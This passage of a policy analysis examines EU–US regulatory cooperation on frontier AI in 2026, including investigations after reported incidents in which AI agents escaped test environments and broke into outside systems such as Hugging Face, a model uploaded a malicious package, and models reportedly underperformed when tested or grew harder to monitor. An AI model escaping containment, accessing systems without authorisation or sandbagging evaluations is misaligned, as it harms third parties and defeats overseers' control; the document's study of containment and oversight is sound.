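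American investigators found that Boeing had not told the FAA enough about the software and that the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. European officials had relied on the FAA, and therefore partly on Boeing. EASA grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. After its own review and flight tests, it let the aircraft return in January 2021, about two months after the FAA, with some additional conditions.

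The US centre's tests have a similar weakness, because the centre works with what developers choose to show it. If the AI Office accepted an American test as proof that a model was safe, it would also accept any gaps in the developer's account. EASA could correct its mistake because it had its own engineers and the legal power to ground an aircraft. The AI Office has comparable legal power but few staff, so it would be tempted to rely on the US centre especially when it could do little checking itself.

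### What the 2024 Dialogue lacks

Under the 2024 Dialogue, neither side has to notify the other of an investigation, and there is no procedure for asking the other to act. Ministers gave officials no rules on evidence or remedies. The AI Office and the US centre have not assessed each other's testers the way the drug regulators assessed each other's inspectors.

The Dialogue also differs from the 1991 competition agreement because it connects an enforcer with a testing body rather than with another enforcer. The FTC is not part of the Dialogue, and under the agreement it deals with the Commission only on competition.

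The two sides could add notification and a timetable for regular meetings through an exchange of letters. Sharing evidence would take longer because it requires a confidentiality arrangement. Mutual recognition should probably come last, if at all. The drug regulators took two decades to reach it, and what testers learn about one AI model may be out of date when its successor appears a few months later.

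### The agents that left their test environments

The AI Office's first major case arose from incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Stan described this as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), the agents in such cases had gone beyond human instructions.

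The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the safety questions covered how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

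By 9 October the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. One topic was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. It is not entirely clear whether these were new requests or the August ones with two of the recipients now known.

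On the same day, the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control over models. The European Commission also put on its agenda AI systems that help improve themselves and how well people can monitor advanced models. The panel's experts warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' reporting.

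In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, which Uuk summarised from a report by the news outlet Rapporteur:

- How many incidents had there been?
- Where had they affected the EU?
- How had the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response?
- What did they know about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor?

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Such investigations can lead to fines. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings or found that either company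 had broken the law.

### Does the AI Act cover tests?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" excludes this work and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape meant its developer had put it into service.

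An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official thought the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

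The argument about risk assessment seems stronger than the one about escape. Neither an escape nor harm in Europe turns a test into a sale. But Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The reference to development would have little purpose if events during development could never matter. A developer could reply that the duty begins only when it puts the model on the market, and that it must then look back at how it built the model.

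The dispute over the Commission's powers therefore depends largely on when each model went on sale. The lawyers who dispute those powers assume that both incidents happened before the models reached the European market. However, Stan identified one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe at the time, it would find it harder to rely on an exemption for unreleased models. It could claim the exemption much more easily for an experimental model that it never sold.

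The companies could also argue that the Commission's powers took effect too late. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. The underlying duties had applied since August 2025, so the Commission might answer that the companies were already breaching them and kept doing so after 2 August. It would have a stronger case if it relied on inadequate answers to its own requests, because the companies gave those answers after its powers took effect.

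### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the inquiry had opened that summer. Officials are examining whether the companies broke the FTC Act, in particular through unfair or deceptive practices. They also planned to request information from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

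On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands of more than 50 pages each. It wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the inquiry cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

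The request for marketing materials makes sense under American consumer law. A company deceives consumers if it misleads them about something important, such as how safe its product is. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC might therefore ask whether a developer promised better safeguards than it had. The AI Office would ask whether the developer had assessed and reduced the risk, whatever it told its customers. Both need to know what happened in the tests, so their factual questions overlap more than their legal ones.

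### The case under a full arrangement

If a full arrangement had linked the AI Office, the FTC and the US centre in the summer of 2026, the FTC would have notified the AI Office when it opened its inquiry, and the AI Office would have told the FTC about its questions to developers. Each could have read the other's draft questions and asked for the same records in the same form.

Nothing currently obliges the EU AI Office and US agencies to tell each other when they open an inquiry. The public learned of the FTC's inquiry from the New York Post, about a month after the Commission had first questioned developers. Either side could notify the other without a new law, but this depends on goodwill.

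The next step would be to compare the companies' answers. For example, a developer might tell the FTC about six incidents and the Commission about four. There might be an innocent explanation, such as two incidents that did not affect Europe or a different definition of an incident. But the developer might also have given the Commission an incomplete answer and could be fined for doing so. Such comparisons would be valuable because the AI Office depends heavily on companies' own reports. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims.

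The case would probably stop here today, because no known confidentiality arrangement would let the Commission send the companies' replies to the FTC. Such an arrangement would be easier to make with the FTC than with the US centre, because the FTC is clearly a regulatory authority.

The FTC could perhaps also share evidence with the AI Office under the SAFE WEB Act, if it accepted that the AI Act prohibits practices "substantially similar" to those the FTC pursues. It could reasonably do so, because it has long treated poor data security as an unfair practice, and failing to contain an agent that can break into other companies' computers is not very different. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's power over data security in 2015, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham. But the AI Act's duties on systemic risk are broader than consumer protection, and the FTC could still refuse on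 public interest grounds. It might well do so, given Washington's objections to European enforcement.

Waivers would avoid the legal argument, but these companies have little reason to sign them. Both face possible penalties on two continents, and OpenAI also faces a California lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, a suit it calls completely without merit. A developer might agree to share a technical account of an incident, to avoid explaining it twice, but refuse to share internal emails about who knew of the risk.

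If the two sides could share the evidence, they might test the models together. The AI Office would require access, and the US centre would help design a sealed environment and measure how often a model tried to leave it.

Working together would help because the behaviour may be rare. Suppose a model tries to leave in 1% of runs and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no attempt in n runs is 0.99ⁿ, or about 22% for 150 runs, so either body could easily miss the problem on its own. If each did 150 runs under the same conditions and they combined the results, the chance would fall to about 5%. Even a 1% rate would matter for behaviour as serious as breaking into other companies' systems.

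Today the US centre could offer little more than general advice on test design unless the developers agreed to a joint test. The centre also has no publicly known role in the FTC's inquiry, so the American bodies may not yet cooperate in the way a joint test would require.

The final step would be a remedy. The FTC often settles cases with a binding order, typically lasting 20 years, that requires a company to change its practices and submit to outside checks. The AI Office can make a developer's commitments binding. Under a full arrangement, the developer could offer both authorities the same plan for containing its tests, and one outside expert could check it and report to both. As in the Cisco case, one authority might close its investigation because the other had secured adequate commitments.

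Coordination would be more useful here than in many merger cases. A merging company can sell a business in one country and keep it in another, but a developer cannot easily contain its tests for Europe alone, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can reach a computer in Paris or Chicago. Any effective European remedy would therefore change how American companies test their models in the United States, which would make a disagreement with Washington more likely.

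Today each authority would have to negotiate separately. If the FTC settled first on weak terms, the developer might tell the AI Office that it had already solved the problem. The AI Office would not have to accept that claim, just as the Commission did not have to accept the Justice Department's settlement with General Electric. But the Office would need enough evidence of its own to explain why the American remedy was inadequate.

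## European access to American models for testing

The AI Office has to be able to run a model to gather its own evidence about it. The developer's documents show only what the company tested and chose to write down. Someone has to test the power plant model to find out whether it still breaks into control systems after the company has promised a fix. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and European officials had to ask whether their testers could rely on getting access to American models.

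### What testers can learn from each kind of access

The simplest access is the kind customers have. The tester opens an account, or connects testing software to the model through the API, and sends requests. This works well for checking safeguards, because the tester can try known jailbreaks and count how often they work, but it is a poor way to measure abilities, because safeguards can hide them. Suppose the power plant model breaks into a test system in 3% of attempts through the public interface. It might be a weak model with no safeguards, or a strong model that would succeed 60% of the time if its safeguards did not stop 95% of those successes (0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03). The tester cannot tell which from the 3% alone, even though a criminal who got past the strong model's safeguards would succeed twenty times as often.

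A version without safeguards would let the tester tell the two models apart, because the strong model would then succeed in about 60% of attempts and the weak one still in 3%. But the tester has to trust the developer's claim that this version is otherwise the same as the model on sale. A model may also perform below its ability if it detects a test, and prompts alone may not reveal this.

Access to the weights helps with both problems. The tester can compare the files with those of the model on sale, train the model a little further to bring out abilities that prompts missed, and examine its internal activity for signs that it is performing below its ability. But the security risk is much greater. Anyone who copies the weights has the model permanently and can train away its safeguards, so a regulator that holds the weights needs security as good as the developer's.

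Internal records are needed to establish what a company knew and did. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A tester with full access to Mythos 5 might get it to do this again, but only logs and staff messages could show how the mistake arose and when Anthropic noticed it.

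The Commission's procedural rules and its power to demand documents cover all of this. But in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argued that the AI Office is blind to the decisions behind a safety claim, such as what a developer counts as "safe" and when it stops testing. She proposed a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. "Blind" seems too strong, since the AI Office can request minutes and emails about a release, which would record many such decisions. But it has to know what to ask for, and the taxonomy would help with that.

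### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as better than most people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Because attackers could misuse the model, the company gave it only to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan and the security firm CrowdStrike. They could use it to look for flaws in their own systems under the Project Glasswing programme. Outside the United States, the only known recipient at first was Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluated the model before the rollout, according to *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*.

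No EU body was on the list, and the AI Office could not yet demand access. The British institute could not demand it either, but it already had a working relationship with Anthropic.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen asking for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice, but OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model of its own. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as promising that the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office had its powers.

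Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. ENISA would become the first EU agency with access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explained that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, so ENISA could not yet run it.

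The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American company, and it called for an AI Office that could test models' hacking abilities itself. The complaint is fair about April and May, but the European side was responsible for at least part of the delay after the offer.

### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a less powerful model that Anthropic had released more widely. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained.

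A US company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, Anthropic said the government had given it no details of the security concern. Anthropic also argued that the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models.

Some early users, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The order interrupted ENISA's negotiations before the agency had started using the model, so *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) is inexact in describing ENISA as cut off.

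Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

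The letter cited two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers found both uses novel. The department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly be necessary if the law already covered it. The rule on military intelligence seems an especially weak basis for refusing a European agency access, unless the department could show that the agency was likely to let the model reach users the rule is meant to keep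 it from.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But on 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department ended the order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The order had lasted 18 days, and the courts may now never decide whether it was lawful. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that the department can withdraw access again when it sees fit.

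### The security argument and the European reply

American officials have a serious reason to restrict such models. A model that finds unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers helps attackers until somebody fixes the flaws. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official later said Washington wanted to review new models first and make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. Each additional organisation with access also adds people who might leak the model and computers from which thieves might steal it.

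This argument justifies a short head start and strict conditions for testers. It is a much weaker case for banning all foreigners, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak too, and a tester's nationality is a poor guide to whether they will keep a model safe. Europeans also run much of the same software, so a long delay would leave them exposed to flaws that American companies already knew about.

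The Commission responded on 14 June that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. The next day Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She added that the episode showed why the EU needed to depend less on foreign technology.

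At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, von der Leyen told leaders that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems, so both would benefit if Europeans could use the best models safely (Hürriyet Daily News). Her argument is a better reply than Virkkunen's assurance that Europe is a trusted partner, because it appeals to an American interest. An attack on a European bank can hurt American banks. Virkkunen's assurance does not establish that a particular European office can protect a particular model. In late May the EU had been unable to start using Mythos because it had no secure arrangement ready.

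### The talks on "trusted partners"

On 16 June the Financial Times reported that the EU and the United States had discussed a scheme to give close allies privileged access to the newest American models. According to Nieuws.nl's Dutch summary, *EU en VS bespreken toegangsregeling tot geavanceerde AI, meldt FT* (2026), Lutnick had raised the idea with European diplomats on the sidelines of the G7 summit. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies (*G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, The Jerusalem Post). A White House official said only that the administration had an open line of communication with its allies.

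Whether the partners are countries or companies matters a lot for oversight. If they were companies, European banks and power firms could scan their own systems, but the AI Office would still have no right to test anything. The published accounts emphasise defence against hackers and do not mention regulators.

French President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress within weeks on broadening access (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). In their joint statement, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination and asked officials to study how advanced AI affects financial stability, productivity and jobs (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*).

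There is no known public record that the scheme was agreed. Lutnick's letter of 26 June referred to "trusted partners", but Anthropic described the organisations the government had approved as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Around the same time, Roberto Viola, who had opened the 2024 Dialogue for the EU, travelled to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration on supply chains. According to *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026), he mainly asked for guarantees of future access to American chips and models, and returned without any.

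Reiners thinks the June order was a hasty reaction rather than an attempt to coerce allies, and that Washington should now guarantee access. In October he wrote that US controls on the most advanced models had "only tightened" since the G7 talks. This is legally wrong, because the department had ended the order, but he has a point in practice. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that in July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington was also deciding which NATO allies could use Mythos.

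Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's institute in September, before the administration dropped its request that developers hold back unreleased models. If Britain could lose access this way, the EU has little reason to expect better treatment without a written agreement.

### What European bodies have received

ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version and more than three months after the company offered access. By then it was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, so outsiders cannot tell whether a reassuring result would reflect limits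 in the model's abilities or its safeguards.

The Next Web overstated what happened when it treated ENISA's tests as one of the first clear examples of the oversight that the AI Act was meant to create. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and Regnier attributed its access to "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic. The threat of legal action may have helped, since the AI Office's powers had taken effect a month earlier, but nobody has shown that it did. There is no known public record of the AI Office using Article 92 to evaluate any American model.

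Voluntary access of this kind could weaken enforcement. The Commission is preparing to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI while ENISA depends on both companies for models it needs in order to protect European networks. Officials could worry about losing that access even if neither company threatens to withdraw it. The AI Office would avoid this problem by using its own powers instead of relying on voluntary access.

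Even with access to American models, the AI Office would need somewhere safe to test them. In July the European Commission announced that it would strengthen Europe's capacity to evaluate models before they go on sale, and that it would work with ENISA on a blueprint for secure access. The new evaluation capacity will support the AI Office and should start operating in 2027, according to CADE's *European Commission presents action plan on cybersecurity and AI*.

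### Models that are not on sale in the EU

The AI Act applies to developers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer does this when it first supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. The AI Office therefore normally has no authority over a model that only American organisations can use. This was the case for Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it for a set of US organisations.

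A restricted release in Europe is different, because the definition does not require a developer to offer the model to the general public. Before the June order, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in the power and water sectors. If a European electricity company received a model this way to protect its network, the developer had probably placed the model on the market. The developer could reply that a limited preview is still a test, but that argument becomes less convincing as more companies rely on the model in their daily work.

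Developers may also sell a model with strong safeguards in Europe and keep a less restricted version for American customers. The AI Office could argue that these are one model with different settings, and request the less restricted version as a form of access to the one sold in Europe. The developer would have a stronger objection if it had trained the two versions differently.

This leaves a gap, because the models that developers hold back from Europe may be the most dangerous. The AI Office can ask to see such a model early, and a developer that hopes to sell it in Europe has a reason to agree, but one with no such plans can refuse.

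### When EU law requires access and US law forbids it

Suppose the power plant model is on sale in Europe and the AI Office demands access to it, but the Commerce Department refuses the developer a licence. The developer then risks a European fine if it withholds access and prosecution in the United States if it gives it. A wilful breach of US export control law can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

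The two laws did not conflict in June because the AI Office had no enforcement powers yet and a ban on all foreign use also kept the models from European customers. A conflict is more likely if Washington lets Europeans buy a model but forbids deeper access to it, for example to its weights or to a version without safeguards. The AI Office would then have to supervise the model with only the access a customer has.

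The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed controls on model weights, but the government never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it in November. The bureau's new restrictions cover chips and computing power, especially for companies from China and other countries of concern, rather than European testing of American models. Another private letter is therefore a greater danger to European testers than published rules are.

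Testers could not avoid the restrictions in such a letter by travelling to the United States. The June order covered foreigners on American soil and treated remote use of a model as an export. Martino Lena noted that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. Under a similar order, those teams would have needed a licence to access the model. The Commission might instead appoint American experts to run the tests in the United States and send back only their findings. This could work unless US authorities decided that detailed findings about hacking were controlled technology.

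The AI Act makes no express exception for a developer whose government forbids it to cooperate. But the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, and a developer that had applied for a licence in good faith would have a strong defence. The ban would not necessarily invalidate the Commission's demand. American courts take a similar view of other countries' laws. In a 1987 case about a French aircraft maker, the Supreme Court held that a French ban on disclosing documents did not stop an American court from ordering disclosure.

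A fine would not get the model tested, but the Commission could put more pressure on the developer by asking it to restrict or withdraw the model, arguing that nobody in Europe could check whether it was safe. The developer would then have a commercial reason to press the US government for a licence. However, the Commission would have to show that the measure was necessary, and European companies would lose a model that some might be using to defend their networks.

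A standing licence for named European testers would be less burdensome for both sides. The US centre and the export licensing bureau both belong to the Commerce Department, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June showed that he could exempt chosen organisations and their foreign employees within two weeks. The department could require background checks and secure premises, and the centre could advise on whether the European arrangements were good enough. Developers would not have to let the centre share their secrets. But the AI Office should not accept a licence that barred it from using the results as evidence, because it could then find that a model was dangerous and be unable to act on that.

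## Trade disputes and pressure on EU enforcement

The AI Office needs the US government's help to get access to models and evidence. The US government also wants the EU to regulate American technology companies less strictly, and has backed this demand with tariffs and visa bans. Officials who meet to discuss test methods could therefore end up discussing whether the Commission should fine an American developer.

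### The American case

In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump argued that foreign governments were using taxes, fines and regulations to take money from American companies, especially in technology, and told officials to consider tariffs in response. The White House singled out two EU laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest platforms may treat smaller rivals, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks. US trade officials called both laws unfair trade barriers in their 2025 survey of foreign markets, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *EU-US tech talks*.

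The administration's main complaint about the AI Act is that it slows innovation. During a visit in April 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, spoke of the Act's "stifling effect" and said Europe was about to miss an economic revolution (Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation*). At the G20 meeting in September, Michael Kratsios presented the "Carolina Principles", which oppose new AI regulators and laws written for a single technology (Pixel Magazine's *Chefe tech da UE diz que os EUA vão ter regras* (2026)).

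The complaint about the burden on American firms is partly justified, because most of the large fines under the AI Act would probably fall on them. But the same rules apply to the French developer Mistral and to Chinese companies that sell in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code of practice, which suggests that the duties are bearable, although Meta refused to sign.

Helberg's argument about growth is weaker, at least for general-purpose models. American developers have to meet the same duties as European ones to sell in Europe, so these duties can hardly explain why Europe has so few leading developers.

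### What "non-negotiable" covers

In August 2025 the European Commission told a campaigner that EU legislation remained "non-negotiable" and that trade talks had no bearing on its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (European Commission, *Response to concern over US influence on DMA enforcement*, 2025). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said again in July 2026 that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

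An assurance about legislation does not cover enforcement. Only the Parliament and the Council can change the AI Act, so the Commission could not trade it away by itself. But the Commission decides which cases to open, when to open them and how large a fine to impose. European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, pointed out that EU law gives the Commission this discretion.

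In the power plant example, the Commission could leave the Act unchanged but wait six months before demanding access to the model, accept weak commitments from the developer, or impose a fine of €20 million where €200 million would be justified. That might satisfy an American negotiator. The promise about enforcement is therefore the one that matters, and in its letter of August 2025 the Commission made it only for the DMA.

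### Tariffs, steel and visas

By June 2025 the US administration had threatened tariffs in retaliation for European fines on American technology companies, according to Reuters' *EU a 'reliable partner' for digital cooperation amid turbulence, tech chief says* (2025). In July the US and the EU agreed on a 15% US tariff on most European goods. They published the details in a joint statement on 21 August and also promised there to address "unjustified digital trade barriers".

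The specific promises under that heading were modest. The EU would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large content companies pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic, and neither side would put customs duties on electronic transmissions. The two sides did not list the AI Act as a barrier, but they also did not define "unjustified", so Washington can argue that the word covers any EU rule it dislikes. Four days after the statement, Trump threatened further tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory.

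Steel and aluminium stayed outside the deal, at a tariff of 50%. Euronews (2025) reported that at a November 2025 meeting in Brussels, the Americans pushed the EU to soften enforcement of its digital rules in exchange for tariff relief on these metals. Margrethe Vestager, who had co-chaired the Leuven meeting for the EU, urged her former colleagues to stand firm.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led the American side in these talks, and his department houses the US centre. When the AI Office asks the centre for help, he therefore has to weigh the chance that good relations between testers will make models safer against the option of withholding help until Brussels gives way on another matter. Nobody has shown that he has withheld help for this purpose.

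The visa measures followed in December 2025, when the State Department imposed US entry bans on five people from the EU and Britain. One was Thierry Breton, who as a commissioner had helped create the DSA, and the others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Less than three weeks earlier, the Commission had fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the DSA. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026), the European Commission condemned the bans as "a dangerous precedent" and promised to keep enforcing the law.

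All of this concerned online platforms rather than AI safety. But the threat of a visa ban also complicates cooperation on testing, because the International Network has held two of its meetings in California. An AI Office official who signs a decision against an American developer might reasonably wonder whether they could attend the next meeting held in the US.

### The one-page partnership draft

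In June 2026, shortly after the Commerce Department had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, the US government proposed an AI partnership to the EU. Bloomberg saw the draft declaration and reported on it on 25 June. It was one page long and, according to Li (2026), in *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's story, it covered three areas:

- "pro-innovation" regulation;
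- joint work on developing and exporting the "AI stack", meaning everything from chips and data centres to models and applications;
- measures to encourage investment in both directions.

This is mainly a trade and industrial agreement, though its passages on minerals, energy and chips also touch on economic security. The published accounts of it do not mention safety tests, the AI Office or the US centre. The 2024 Dialogue was also vague, but its stated purpose was to let scientists exchange information about risks.

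Some member states feared that the United States would use the partnership to promote its own technology. They had reason to, because the Commerce Department was already setting up a programme to export complete packages of American AI. By July it had received 78 applications from groups of companies, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by GPPi, a Berlin think tank. At least 51% of the value of the hardware in each package should normally be American. GPPi warned that Washington could make access to restricted technology conditional on buying the rest of the package. It also thought that the programme was aimed mainly at Chinese competition in countries such as Brazil and Kenya, and that Europe was not its main focus.

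For the AI Office, the most important phrase in the draft declaration is "pro-innovation" regulation. It could mean shorter forms and clearer guidance, which the Commission also wants, or it could mean fewer investigations. Even if the declaration had no legal force, American officials could quote it whenever the AI Office opened a case. No known public record shows that the EU signed it.

### Pax Silica and its upgrade

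The EU did join another American initiative, Pax Silica, that week. The State Department had launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and other goods that AI needs, and to reduce dependence on China. The EU was not a founding member, and its governments disagreed about joining. MLex's *EU splits on US-led initiative* described the choice as weighing access to AI chips against the risk to Europe's strategic autonomy.

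Sweden and Finland joined Pax Silica early. According to Li, the Commission then came to see joint entry as a way to prevent a split among member states. France was the main sceptic. Writing in a Chinese state newspaper, Tao cited a Euronews report that France saw the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe" (*EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, 2026). The EU joined in late June with Germany, the Netherlands and Greece, and further entries that week were due to bring membership to 24 (*EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative*, Brussels Report, 2026).

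Pax Silica deals with trade and economic security. The Commission described the declaration as a legally non-binding political statement, so joining did not limit the AI Office's powers. Neither the office nor the US centre has a publicly known role in it. But Roberto Viola, who signed for the EU, heads the department that includes the AI Office, and Helberg, who runs the initiative, is a leading critic of the AI Act. Helberg told the Financial Times that Pax Silica would promote "innovation sovereignty", which he contrasted with the "digital sovereignty" that many European politicians want.

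In November the United States tried to turn the alliance into a wider economic security pact. EU governments objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risks to their regulatory autonomy (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). On 15 November ten countries signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed.

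The signatories agreed to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports and energy networks, and "sensitive technologies", which include software and knowledge whose theft or transfer could give hostile actors an advantage. They also called for stronger enforcement of national policies against "undue access, influence or control", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

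The European objection to vague definitions is practical. A model's weights would fit the description of a sensitive technology, and detailed methods for testing how well a model can hack might too. If the EU had signed, the US government could have argued that the AI Office's demand for weights was a form of undue access. The AI Office would have had a good answer, since the signatories were plainly thinking of thieves and hostile states, but it is better off avoiding the dispute.

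Staying out also has a drawback for the EU. The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and one on security and resilience. The security group is the closest to the US centre's work, although the centre has no publicly known role in it. If the group discusses how to protect models from theft, Britain, Japan and Singapore will take part and the EU may not. It is too early to say how much the EU would miss, because the declaration leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

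### The digital dialogue

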